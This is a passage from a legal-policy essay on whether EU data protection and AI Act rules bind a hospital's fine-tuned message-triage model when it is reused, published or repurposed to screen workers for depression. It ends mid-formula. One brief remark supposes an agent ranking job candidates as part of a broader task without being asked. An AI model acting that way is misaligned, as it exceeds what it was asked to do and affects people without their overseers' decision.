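| Likely result | Compatible | Doubtful | Incompatible |

The link between purposes is the easiest factor to apply to models. Move C fails this factor even though the model may be very good at detecting depression, because the CJEU required a link between purposes, and a shared ability doesn't provide one.

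Move B is harder to judge. Patients write to the hospital because they want an answer, so replying to their messages is in one sense closer to their wishes than sorting them. If the hospital told patients that software would reply and let them ask for a nurse instead, it could argue that the new use met their expectations. Move B is weakest on consequences, because nobody would catch a dangerous reply. Having a nurse approve every reply would mostly solve that problem, but it would be a milder change than Move B.

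The GDPR's context factor concerns the relationship between the people in the data and the controller, such as a patient and her hospital. The workers in Move C have no relationship with the hospital whose patients' messages trained the model. Anyone applying the factor to the model therefore has to consider what workers expect of their employer as well as what patients expected of the hospital.

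Read literally, the GDPR's consequences factor concerns the people whose data the controller reuses. If those are the patients in the training set, Move C hardly affects them, because the employer is judging other people. To be of any use for models, the factor must cover everyone the model is used on.

Two of the factors are much less useful for a model. The first is the nature of the training data, which is the same in all three moves, so it can make an assessor more cautious about all of them but can't distinguish between them. What the model can reveal about people would be a better guide. The second is safeguards, and the GDPR's own examples protect the records. Replacing patients' names with codes before training may keep their identities from leaking, but the finished model would detect signs of mental illness just as well. The safeguards that matter for a model are limits on its outputs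 and a person who can correct them.

The employer must also apply the compatibility test to its workers' messages, which the test covers directly, not by analogy. The workers wrote the messages to do their jobs. Inferring illness from them is a new purpose that is only weakly linked to that one, produces sensitive results and has serious consequences. Existing law may therefore block Move C even if nobody binds models to their purposes.

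However, the compatibility test restricts only the reuse of data, so it doesn't apply when an organisation collects new data for the objectionable purpose from the start. An employer could launch a "wellbeing chat", announce in advance that it would analyse workers' messages for signs of illness, and use the hospital's model to do it. There would be no earlier purpose to compare with the new one. The employer would still need a legal basis and a legitimate purpose, but the model would be doing something very different from sorting messages for nurses. This is one of the better arguments for attaching a purpose to the model as well as to the data.

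### Compatible but unsafe

Move A passes the test most easily. The second hospital could complete the assessment without running the model, and would correctly conclude that it had the same kind of purpose as the original and that patients would probably accept it. But if the new patients describe chest pain in words that were rare in the training messages, the model may put them near the bottom of the queue.

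The consequences factor comes closest to covering this, because a careful controller would list a missed emergency among the possible consequences of the move. But Article 6(4) does not require the controller to measure how often that happens, and it sets no standard like the 80% that Basu and colleagues demanded for tools working without a clinician. The GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate for their purpose. That requirement might apply to a wrong urgency level stored in a patient's record, but it does not give the hospital a particular test to run before the move.

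A tool's success also doesn't make the data sharing behind it lawful. The Royal Free reported successful outcomes from its trial, and the ICO welcomed them, but the way the trust had shared patients' records was still unlawful.

Since the list in Article 6(4) is open, a controller could add evidence of safety as a sixth factor. It would be better to make it a separate condition, because weighing factors together can let strength in one make up for weakness in another. A very close link between the original and new purposes might then excuse poor test results, even though a tool that misses half of the emergencies at a new hospital is unacceptable however similar that hospital is to the first.

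### Controllers as judges in their own cause

Article 6(4) leaves the first decision to the controller, which usually wants to find the new use compatible. Digi maintained that its purpose had not changed, and the Royal Free described testing a prototype as direct care. The Royal Free carried out a privacy assessment only after DeepMind had the data. The audit that followed led to a dispute. In *Common law duty of confidentiality and the Royal Free London NHS Hospital* (2018), the ICO asked Caldicott for her views on how the audit report had handled the duty of confidence, understanding that they might be quite different.

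Defenders of the test can reply that outsiders can overrule the controller. The GDPR requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it has complied, and in both cases outsiders examined what the organisation had done and rejected its description. But unlike a taxpayer, who files a return that an inspector may check, a controller has no general duty under the GDPR to send its compatibility assessment to anyone. The authority in Digi's case learned of the test database because a hacker had found it. The Royal Free agreement became a public controversy after *New Scientist* reported on it in April 2016, about seven months after the parties had signed it.

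Self-assessment would be weaker still for models. An organisation that reuses its own customers' data at least risks damaging its relationship with them. With a copied model, whoever wanted the copy would make the assessment, and in Move C that is the employer. The hospital is better placed to make it, since it knows what the model learned and can still refuse to hand over the weights. Before handing over the copy, it should ask someone who does not stand to gain from the move to write and date the assessment.

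## Whether data protection law reaches the model itself

The GDPR restricts what the hospital does with its patients' messages. It also restricts what the hospital does with the model, but only if the model contains personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In that case, the hospital discloses patients' data whenever it hands over a copy, and must justify doing so. Otherwise, the GDPR doesn't limit who the hospital can give the model to, and applies again only when the recipient runs somebody's messages through it.

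The answer is uncertain because of how training works. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights but doesn't store copies of the messages in them, and nobody could recover most of the messages. But language models do memorise some passages, especially unusual ones and ones that appear several times in the training data. If a patient wrote about a rare disease and named her village, someone who typed the first few words of her message into the model might get the rest.

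### What counts as an anonymous model

National regulators had no common position on whether data protection law applies to the model itself, so in September 2024 the Irish regulator put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, the EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case whether one is.

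A model passes the EDPB's test only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by statistical inference, or obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

An attacker can use statistical inference to learn about people in the training data without recovering any text. A model often gives more confident answers about examples it was trained on, so an attacker who has one of a patient's messages can sometimes work out whether it was in the training set. For the hospital's model, confirming that the message was in the training set would be enough to show that the person had been a patient there.

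The hospital would have to document why it thinks its model is anonymous. According to the EDPB, the evidence can include steps to limit the personal data used in training, make people harder to identify and prevent personal data from being extracted, as well as tests of how well the model resists attack. The hospital could strip names and dates of birth from the messages before fine-tuning, then pay a specialist to try to extract messages from the finished model.

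Restricting the hospital's software to four possible outputs would make it much harder to attack the model through queries, but would not protect it from someone who had the weights. A model might therefore pass the test while it stays on the hospital's server and fail it once the hospital publishes the weights.

Some fine-tuned models can't qualify as anonymous because they are built to supply information about a person whose data they were trained on. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person's voice in order to imitate it.

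### Hamburg's contrary view

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection regulator argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which are often only fragments of words, and the model stores numerical relationships between them. The regulator reasoned that a fragment of a name doesn't identify anyone, and that a model that produces a full name assembles it anew from probabilities. Researchers had extracted training text from such models, but the regulator thought this could take too much effort to count legally as a realistic means of identifying people.

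If this view is right, keeping a copy of a language model would not count as processing personal data. People could demand access to the inputs and outputs of a company's AI system, or have them corrected or erased, but they would have no such rights over the model itself. And if a developer broke the law in training a model, later use of the model would not be unlawful for that reason.

The argument that a model contains only tokens, not readable names, is weak. A compressed patient register contains no readable names either, but it is still personal data because anyone can unpack it. The EDPB rightly tests whether someone can get the information back.

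The argument from effort is better, at least for a general-purpose model. When a developer trains a model on billions of pages, the chance that somebody will recover a particular person's details may be tiny. The argument is less convincing for the hospital's model, which was trained on a few years of messages from one hospital, perhaps several times over. An attacker would know what kind of text to look for and roughly whose. So even someone who accepts Hamburg's view of general-purpose models has reason to doubt that it applies to a model fine-tuned on a small set of medical messages.

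### Data that are personal only to some

A September 2025 CJEU ruling complicates the matter further, although the case did not involve AI. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Spain's Banco Popular to comment on whether they were entitled to compensation. It passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, replacing the commenters' names with codes that only the SRB could match to people. Several commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

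In *EDPS v SRB*, the CJEU held that an opinion relates to the person who expresses it, so the comments were information about their authors. Whether the coded comments were personal data in Deloitte's hands depended on whether Deloitte could reasonably identify the authors. But an organisation's duty to inform people of who will receive their data arises when it collects the data, and at that point the SRB knew who had written each comment. The duty therefore applied whether or not Deloitte could identify the authors.

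The case concerned the separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. If the same reasoning applies to models, one file could be personal data for one holder and not for another. Suppose the hospital's model sometimes reproduces the sentence "my tremor has been worse since the harvest". The hospital can use the original messages to look up who wrote it, but an employer in another city probably can't.

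On that reading, the hospital would have to tell its patients that others might receive copies of the model, but the employer would owe the patients nothing. The rule would not protect the workers, since the model never contained information about them.

### Models trained unlawfully

The Irish regulator also asked what happens to a model if its developer broke the law in training it, as the hospital would have done if it had no valid legal basis for using the old messages. The EDPB's answer depends on who uses the model afterwards and whether the model still contains personal data.

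| Who uses the model | Does it still contain patients' data? | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital itself | Yes | Regulators decide case by case whether training and use had separate purposes, and how far the first breach affects the later use. |
| Another organisation | Yes | Regulators consider whether the new user properly checked that the model had not been developed unlawfully. |
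| Either | No, because the hospital made the model anonymous first | The GDPR does not apply to the model, so the earlier breach should not affect its use. |

The new user should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach, and should check more thoroughly when the new use is riskier. The second hospital in Move A therefore can't rely only on the first hospital's assurances. Regulators can still punish the original breach and may in some cases order the developer to delete the model.

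In the last row, the GDPR still covers any personal data that the new user feeds into the model. The employer in Move C would have to justify processing its workers' messages, but not possessing a model built to help patients.

Making a model anonymous protects the patients, and the hospital ought to do it. But it also removes the GDPR's main control over where the model goes, without reducing the model's ability to recognise depression. The awkward result is that a hospital that trained its model carelessly, leaving traces of messages in the weights, would face tighter limits on passing it on than one that had trained it well.

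The EDPB left open whether a model's later use must be compatible with the purpose for which the developer collected the training data. It excluded this compatibility test from its opinion, along with sensitive data and impact assessments, and noted only that the test might be relevant and that regulators should assess whether it applies. If a model contains personal data, the case for applying the test to a transfer is strong, because giving data to someone else is a form of processing. The employer's best defence would be that the model is anonymous. The dispute would then be about how well the model resists attacks on patients' privacy, which has little to do with why people object to screening workers for mental illness.

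### Reviewing the impact assessment when the risk changes

The GDPR's duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment applies whether or not the model contains personal data. Under Article 35, a controller must complete the assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The controller must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. The duty covers large-scale processing of health data, so the hospital would almost certainly need an assessment before using even an anonymous model to sort its patients' messages.

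Article 35(11) requires the controller to check, where necessary, that its processing still matches the assessment, "at least when there is a change of the risk". In its 2017 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party said a new assessment could be needed if, for example, a new technology comes into use or personal data is used for a different purpose.

This is the closest the GDPR comes to requiring a fresh evaluation when the deployment context changes. Because a change in risk triggers the requirement, it also applies when the official purpose stays the same. If the nurses stopped opening messages with the lowest urgency level, the hospital would have to review its assessment even though nobody had decided to use the model differently. It would certainly have to do so before Move B, because the original assessment relied on a nurse reading every message.

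In Moves A and C, the recipient is a new controller and needs its own assessment. Article 35 doesn't oblige the first hospital to share its assessment, but the second hospital has good reason to ask for it.

The duty has two weaknesses as a safety rule. First, Article 35 doesn't explicitly require a controller to test the model on the new patients, and it sets no error rate above which a use is barred, so a hospital could comply by writing about risks it had never measured. Second, the regulator may never see the assessment, because a controller has to consult the regulator only if its own assessment shows that a high risk would remain without further measures, and it doesn't have to publish anything. The maximum fine for failing to carry out or review an assessment is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is half the maximum for breaching purpose limitation.

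### Attaching the purpose to the model

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the law would still have a gap even if regulators treated every trained model as personal data. The GDPR would then protect the people whose data went into the model. In their example, volunteer patients provide the data for a model that detects depression from a person's voice, but the people harmed are applicants to an insurer that uses the model.

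Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules. The first would tie a model's training, use and transfer to the original purposes of its training data, so the research group could not sell the model to the insurer. But the group could hand over the anonymised recordings instead, and the insurer could train its own model. The second rule therefore covers datasets. Anyone who trains a model on a dataset would have to prove why it was originally collected and show that the model's training and use follow those purposes. As a warning, they cite UK Biobank, a large collection of volunteers' health data, which shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies.

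Both rules would apply to anonymous data and anonymous models, which the GDPR does not cover. Their strictness would depend on how broadly a developer may word the purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example, "medical care", would exclude the employer in Move C but allow Move B, in which patients receive medical answers that no nurse has checked. A purpose as narrow as the hospital's own statement would make even Move A unlawful. A legislature that adopted the proposal would have to say how precise a purpose must be, as the Article 29 Working Party did for data.

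One argument for binding a model to its original purpose is about trust. Ethics committees and public funders approve a medical project because of what it promises patients, and volunteers join for similar reasons. Years later, after a merger, a company that nobody had heard of when the project began may put the model to harmful use. A committee can't weigh that risk in advance, but it could rely on a rule that kept the model in medicine.

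In their argument from power, they go further and hold that a trained model is a risk merely by existing, and that the risk grows as public control over its possible uses shrinks. On this view, regulators should act before anyone misuses the model. But the same reasoning applies to most language models, so regulators can't use it to tell which ones need controlling.

The argument from predicted private facts is a better guide. The insurer estimates the applicant's illness from her voice, using patterns learned from other people. She may never have told anyone about the illness, or even know of it herself. Mühlhoff has elsewhere called the interest at stake "predictive privacy". The volunteers who agreed to share their recordings helped make such estimates possible for every future applicant, none of whom had a say. Limiting who may see the recordings doesn't protect applicants from these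 estimates.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept that the GDPR applies when the insurer uses the model on a particular applicant, but they think it does little to protect people who aren't in a position to refuse.

They would also make developers register any model that allowed a high-risk secondary use, whatever its original purpose, with a supervisory authority. This could be one set up under the AI Act or the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The authority would then know that a model existed before anyone complained about it. But nearly every language model could serve some high-risk use, and an authority could do little with a list of them all. A list confined to models fine-tuned on health data, or fine-tuned to infer sensitive facts about people, would be much shorter and still include the hospital's model.

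### Objections to binding the model

General-purpose models are the hardest case for the proposal because they have no single purpose. Their developers train them on many kinds of text, from recipes to court judgments, that people wrote for different reasons. Taken literally, the rule on datasets would stop anyone from training such a model. Developers could avoid that by declaring that they had collected the text "to train language models", but then the rule would restrict nothing.

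Supporters can reply that the rule should cover only fine-tuned models, whose developers know what the models are for. That is sensible, but if the law barred the employer from using the hospital's model, the employer could still instruct a general-purpose model to look for signs of depression in the same messages. The results might be less accurate, since fine-tuned models were clearly better than general ones at judging urgency in the studies of patient messages described earlier. But the restriction would not prevent the screening, and the advantage of fine-tuned models may shrink as general ones improve.

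This strengthens another objection, that harm arises in use. The hospital's model does not affect workers while it sits unused on the employer's disk. A ban on screening workers for mental illness would cover the hospital's model, a general-purpose model and a psychologist hired to read the emails, while a rule binding fine-tuned models to their original purposes would cover only the first.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that regulators often can't see how a model is used. Enforcement of data protection law is poor, and a company can hide the prediction inside a larger system. They want the law to apply earlier, before the model is used, as it does with other harms that are hard to undo. A rule on transfers would also let regulators hold the supplier responsible. An employer may hide what it does with a model, but a public hospital that sold it the model would have a contract and a record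 of the payment. This argument is weaker when the employer downloads the model anonymously, because there is no sale to find. Banning the harmful use has to come first, and controlling transfers can support the ban where there are few copies and the holders are known.

A more familiar complaint is that beneficial reuse would be lost. Many scholars have found purpose limitation incompatible with data mining, which is valuable because it finds things nobody was looking for. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier respond that their rule targets the trained model and its context of use, not the input data, and so leaves research freer than critics fear. Their response is only partly right, since their definition restricts the training of models as well as their use and transfer.

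A better law would copy the GDPR's flexibility as well as its principle of purpose limitation. It could allow any use compatible with a model's original purpose, treat research favourably and let the authority that keeps the register decide doubtful cases. The hospital could then lend its model to researchers looking for drug side effects, but not to the employer. This would be milder than Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal but would still prevent the sale to the insurer.

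Open weights pose a practical problem for binding. Once the hospital has published its model, nobody can recall the weights, and only the licence ties them to their purpose. Supporters of binding can point out that the proposed rule covers transfer, so it would apply before publication, while the hospital still had the only copy.

Withholding the weights of a model like the hospital's would do little harm, because another hospital could ask for a copy and explain why it wanted one. Withholding general-purpose models would do far more harm; the hospital, for example, built its own model from one it had downloaded. No European rule would stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a similar model. Binding is therefore most practical for specialised models that have not yet been published.

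### The pending changes to the GDPR

Scholars are debating a stricter rule, but the EU's governments want to make it easier to use personal data for AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* explains that a new article would have recognised developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. Companies would still have had to show that the processing was necessary, weigh their interests against people's rights and give everyone an unconditional right to object.

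The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first rejected the new article, Article 88c, in a compromise text of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a further compromise in May deleted it. Denmark objected in the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that, without the article, it was difficult to see any real simplification for AI.

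Ireland took over the Council presidency in July and put the clause back. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) reports that a leaked Irish draft in September revived doubts about Ireland's neutrality, since many large technology companies run their European operations from Dublin. Barry Colfer, of a Dublin research institute, told the newspaper that Ireland's position was not unique and reflected divisions within the EU. Germany and other large countries informally supported the idea.

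On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its position, which includes the clause, now numbered Article 88bis. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the text would let an organisation process personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, without asking for consent. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis.

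The privacy organisation noyb called this "digital expropriation". In *AI* (2026), it argued that the clause would automatically treat a company's interest in AI as outweighing people's rights. Companies could use data that people had entered decades ago, and data about people who had never been their customers. In noyb's view, the safeguards add nothing because the articles they refer to already apply to any processing. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had already criticised the proposed rule in *The Digital Omnibus* because it might create a presumption that reusing data on a large scale is acceptable.

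Cornelißen reads the clause more mildly. Many developers already rely on legitimate interests, as Meta did in the Cologne case, and the clause would confirm in law that they can. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, because Article 6(1)(f) itself requires it. If this is right, noyb overstates the change, though its point about the safeguards still holds. The right to object also has a practical limit. As ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* noted about the Commission's version, once a developer has trained a model, there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution.

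The Council's case for the package is mainly economic. Ireland's minister Thomas Byrne said it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" while keeping established policy goals (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A clear legal basis would particularly help small developers, who can't afford years of litigation over whether their training was lawful. Schrems expects the opposite, because the largest companies already hold the most data.

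The clause would be of little help to the hospital or the employer, because both deal with health data, which need a further exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. The Council would create one for AI, but only for sensitive data that end up in a training set incidentally. According to Cornelißen, a developer that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, stop them from appearing in the model's output or reaching third parties. This exception would not cover the hospital, which used its patients' health data deliberately, or the employer, which would be looking for signs of illness on purpose. The hospital would still have to rely on an existing exception, such as the one for providing care.

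The clause also would not settle whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one, because the GDPR treats a legal basis and a compatible purpose as separate requirements. But a company that wanted to train on old customer records could argue that legislators had approved of the aim, and a regulator might find that argument harder to reject.

Another change bears directly on whether a model contains personal data. The Commission wanted to redefine personal data so that information need not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person it describes. The EU's data protection authorities opposed this, and the Council kept the existing definition. However, the Council's new Article 25a would apply much the same idea to pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data would not be personal for a third party that couldn't identify the people in it, but would become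 personal again if that party passed it to someone who could.

The article resembles the ruling in *EDPS v SRB* and, as Cornelißen describes it, deals with data, not models. A company that had bought a model could still argue by analogy that any patient data in the weights are not personal data in its hands. If regulators accepted that, the GDPR would apply to fewer holders of models, and the gap that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe would widen.

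None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although Germany's known complaints concerned matters such as cookies and the lack of a prior impact assessment, not the AI clause. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. In June, a joint draft report by two of its committees largely kept the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). But members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and privacy (noyb, *Ranking*, 2026), and in October *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) found the camps in Parliament still far apart.

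On 19 November a broad coalition urged European legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights in the name of simplification. The French human rights league (LDH) published the appeal as *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). Once Parliament has a position, it will negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission, and any of these clauses could change or disappear. Until then, the hospital has to follow the current GDPR.

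## When product safety law requires a new assessment

The GDPR requires a controller to review its impact assessment when the risk changes, but product safety law goes further. A company that sells lifts or gas boilers in the EU must first show that they meet safety requirements, and anyone who later alters one so much that it becomes a different product must do so again. The AI Act applies the same idea to AI systems, and a new purpose is one of the changes that can require a new assessment.

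The idea comes from the "Blue Guide", the European Commission's 2022 handbook on product rules. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, sets out the handbook's three criteria. An altered product counts as new if all three are met: the change to its performance, purpose or type was not foreseen in the first risk assessment, the hazard is different or the risk is higher, and someone then supplies the product or puts it into use. CERRE's members include regulators and companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the series that includes the study.

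### Which systems need an assessment

The AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" only for high-risk systems. In this assessment, the provider must show that the system meets requirements such as those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Some systems are high-risk because their intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment and education. Others are high-risk because of their role in products that the EU already regulates for safety, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, systems in this second group must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body.

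A component can count as a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger people or property. The draft gives the example of software that adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, but it counts if a failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating doesn't count, because a failure would cause discomfort or a higher bill. The provider chooses the stated purpose but has much less control over the effects of a failure.

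The hospital's sorting tool might be high-risk by either route. Annex III lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The tool's sole purpose is to find urgent messages, which supports including it in that category, although the hospital could argue that it handles ordinary messages and that the hospital's website tells patients to phone in an emergency.

The other route is medical device law. Software that helps clinicians decide how to treat patients is usually a medical device, and a company selling it would normally need an outside body to assess it. But Article 5(5) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation exempts a hospital that makes a device for its own patients, on several conditions, including that it doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity. If the exemption applies, the tool needs no outside assessment and probably isn't high-risk by this route.

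### What counts as a substantial modification

The AI Act's term for a change that requires a new assessment is "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines it, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The change must come after the system has gone on the market or into service, and the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the first conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

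If the hospital's tool is high-risk, retraining that makes it less accurate for elderly patients could affect its compliance, even though its purpose stays the same. Using the tool for a new job would change its purpose, however well it worked.

Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, whether the provider intends to distribute the modified system or the current deployer keeps using it (SpringLex, 2024). The hospital therefore couldn't avoid the assessment by using the new version only internally.

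The definition may leave a gap, because it begins with "a change to an AI system". Suppose an employer has a high-risk tool for ranking job applicants and uses it, unaltered, to choose employees for promotion. The employer could argue that it has changed only the use, not the system. The Act's preamble suggests otherwise, since it treats a system as new whenever its intended purpose changes (DATUREX, *Recital 128*). CERRE also thinks that a shift from one use on the Annex III list to another can be assumed to be substantial. That is the more sensible reading, since an unaltered copy can do as much harm as an altered one. But a preamble can't override an article, and the courts haven't tested the point yet.

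Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning in use. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it and documented it. The hospital could plan to retrain its tool every month on new messages and set the lowest accuracy it would accept. Updates within those limits could go ahead, but an update that added a new kind of data would need separate consideration.

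CERRE notes that, under the Blue Guide, providers doing a new assessment don't have to repeat tests on aspects of the product that the modification doesn't affect. This partly answers the objection that a duty to retest would be too expensive for small clinics. A clinic that adds a second language to a sorting tool would have to test the tool in that language, but it could keep its earlier evidence on security.

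### How a user becomes a provider

The party that makes the change also takes on the provider's duties. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives three ways in which this can happen to a deployer or another third party:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- it modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

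The last of these doesn't depend on any change to the software. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with standard instructions, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of what it uses the model for, although nobody has retrained the model.

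An employer could avoid a rule that bound only fine-tuned models by using a general-purpose model instead, but under Article 25 it could still become a provider.

The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this help explicitly includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, an explanation of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. For example, a second hospital could learn that the first hospital's model often misjudges messages about chest pain.

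The original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The hospital should say this in its documents, so that it never has to help an employer screen workers. The same statement could also release it from helping another hospital, but it could still offer other hospitals the information by contract.

CERRE notes that the Act doesn't specify what form such a restriction must take or whether the provider must back it up with technical safeguards. The Act also doesn't appear to require a new provider to tell the original one about the change, so the hospital might never find out that an employer was using its model.

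Article 25 is hardest to apply when nobody decides to change the purpose. CERRE describes a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. The human resources department uses it to summarise CVs, and some employees start asking it to compare candidates. If this makes the company a provider, many ordinary employers will become providers too, but if it doesn't, AI screening can become established through habit. Agents make the problem worse, because an agent might rank candidates as one step in a broader task without being asked.

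### The amended dates

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them just before most were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and set two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment;
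- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. National governments had also been slow to set up the bodies that would supervise and assess systems. By October 2026, only one of the standards, on quality management, had come out, according to European Parliament Research.

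Systems already in use get more lenient treatment. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an Annex III system placed on the market before 2 December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not anyone modifies them.

Orrick is paraphrasing; the original 2024 text of Article 111(2) referred to "significant changes in their designs". An older system given a new purpose without a redesign might not meet that description, even if the new purpose would make it a new system under the preamble. An employer that started using such a system to screen workers in November 2027 might argue that it could continue indefinitely, as long as it did not change the software. The Commission's guidance should say that a new purpose ends the exemption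 for older systems.

### Where routine updates end

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to explain how the rules on substantial modification work in practice (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 96*). The subject is on the list of planned guidance in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Article 96 sets no deadline for this guidance, and no draft appears to have been public by early December 2026. In the meantime, CERRE's study offers worked examples.

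In the main example, a retailer buys a high-risk system that its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then starts using it to evaluate employees for promotion as well. It feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate the system, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the first assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification.

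CERRE then varies the example to show how quickly the answer becomes uncertain.

| Change | What stays the same | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies | Data and functions | The system affects a wider group of people |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest year of applications | Purpose and kind of data | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
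| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Code and training data | Different people get through |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Purpose | Accuracy changes significantly |

Whether any of these is substantial depends largely on what the vendor covered in its first assessment. The vendor can choose a broad assessment, which costs more at the start but saves customers from doing their own later, or a narrow one, which leaves the cost to the first customer who wants something different.

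A broad assessment needs evidence to support it. Article 10(4) of the AI Act requires the data behind a high-risk system to take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the provider intends it to be used. A provider that describes the intended use as "for all French hospitals" would therefore need data that reflect more than a single Paris hospital.

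Another of CERRE's examples shows how a system can become less safe without anyone changing it or its purpose. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses the score to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily a ward alarm should sound. The vendor of the first system retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the scores no longer mean quite what they did when the other two vendors validated their systems, so the ward alarm may start to miss patients who are getting worse. An assessment of each modification by itself would find no substantial modification, so the hospital would have to test the three systems together.

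CERRE proposes that the Commission's guidance should include general criteria, lists of changes that do and don't qualify, and a typology of changes. The typology would cover changes to the model, the surrounding software, the safeguards and the organisation that uses the system, including its human oversight. Such guidance could cover the case in which nurses stop opening messages marked least urgent, which inspecting the software would not reveal.

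The study also warns against a definition so broad that providers stop improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. The concern is reasonable, though it also suits the companies that contributed to the series. If a vendor had to repeat its assessment after every correction, it would save up corrections, and patients would be exposed to known errors for longer. CERRE suggests periodic checks on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. For a tool retrained every month, that seems better than a full assessment each time or none at all, although CERRE acknowledges that the checks would add to providers' costs.

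### The one-third threshold for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, who must, for example, document how they trained and tested their models. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) announced guidelines on who has to follow these rules. The guidelines are not binding, but according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, they are a good indication of how regulators are likely to enforce the Act.

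Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computing power as an indicator, and presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of a fixed amount, which is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities". The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

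A rough calculation shows how far the hospital is from this threshold. A common estimate of the computing power needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

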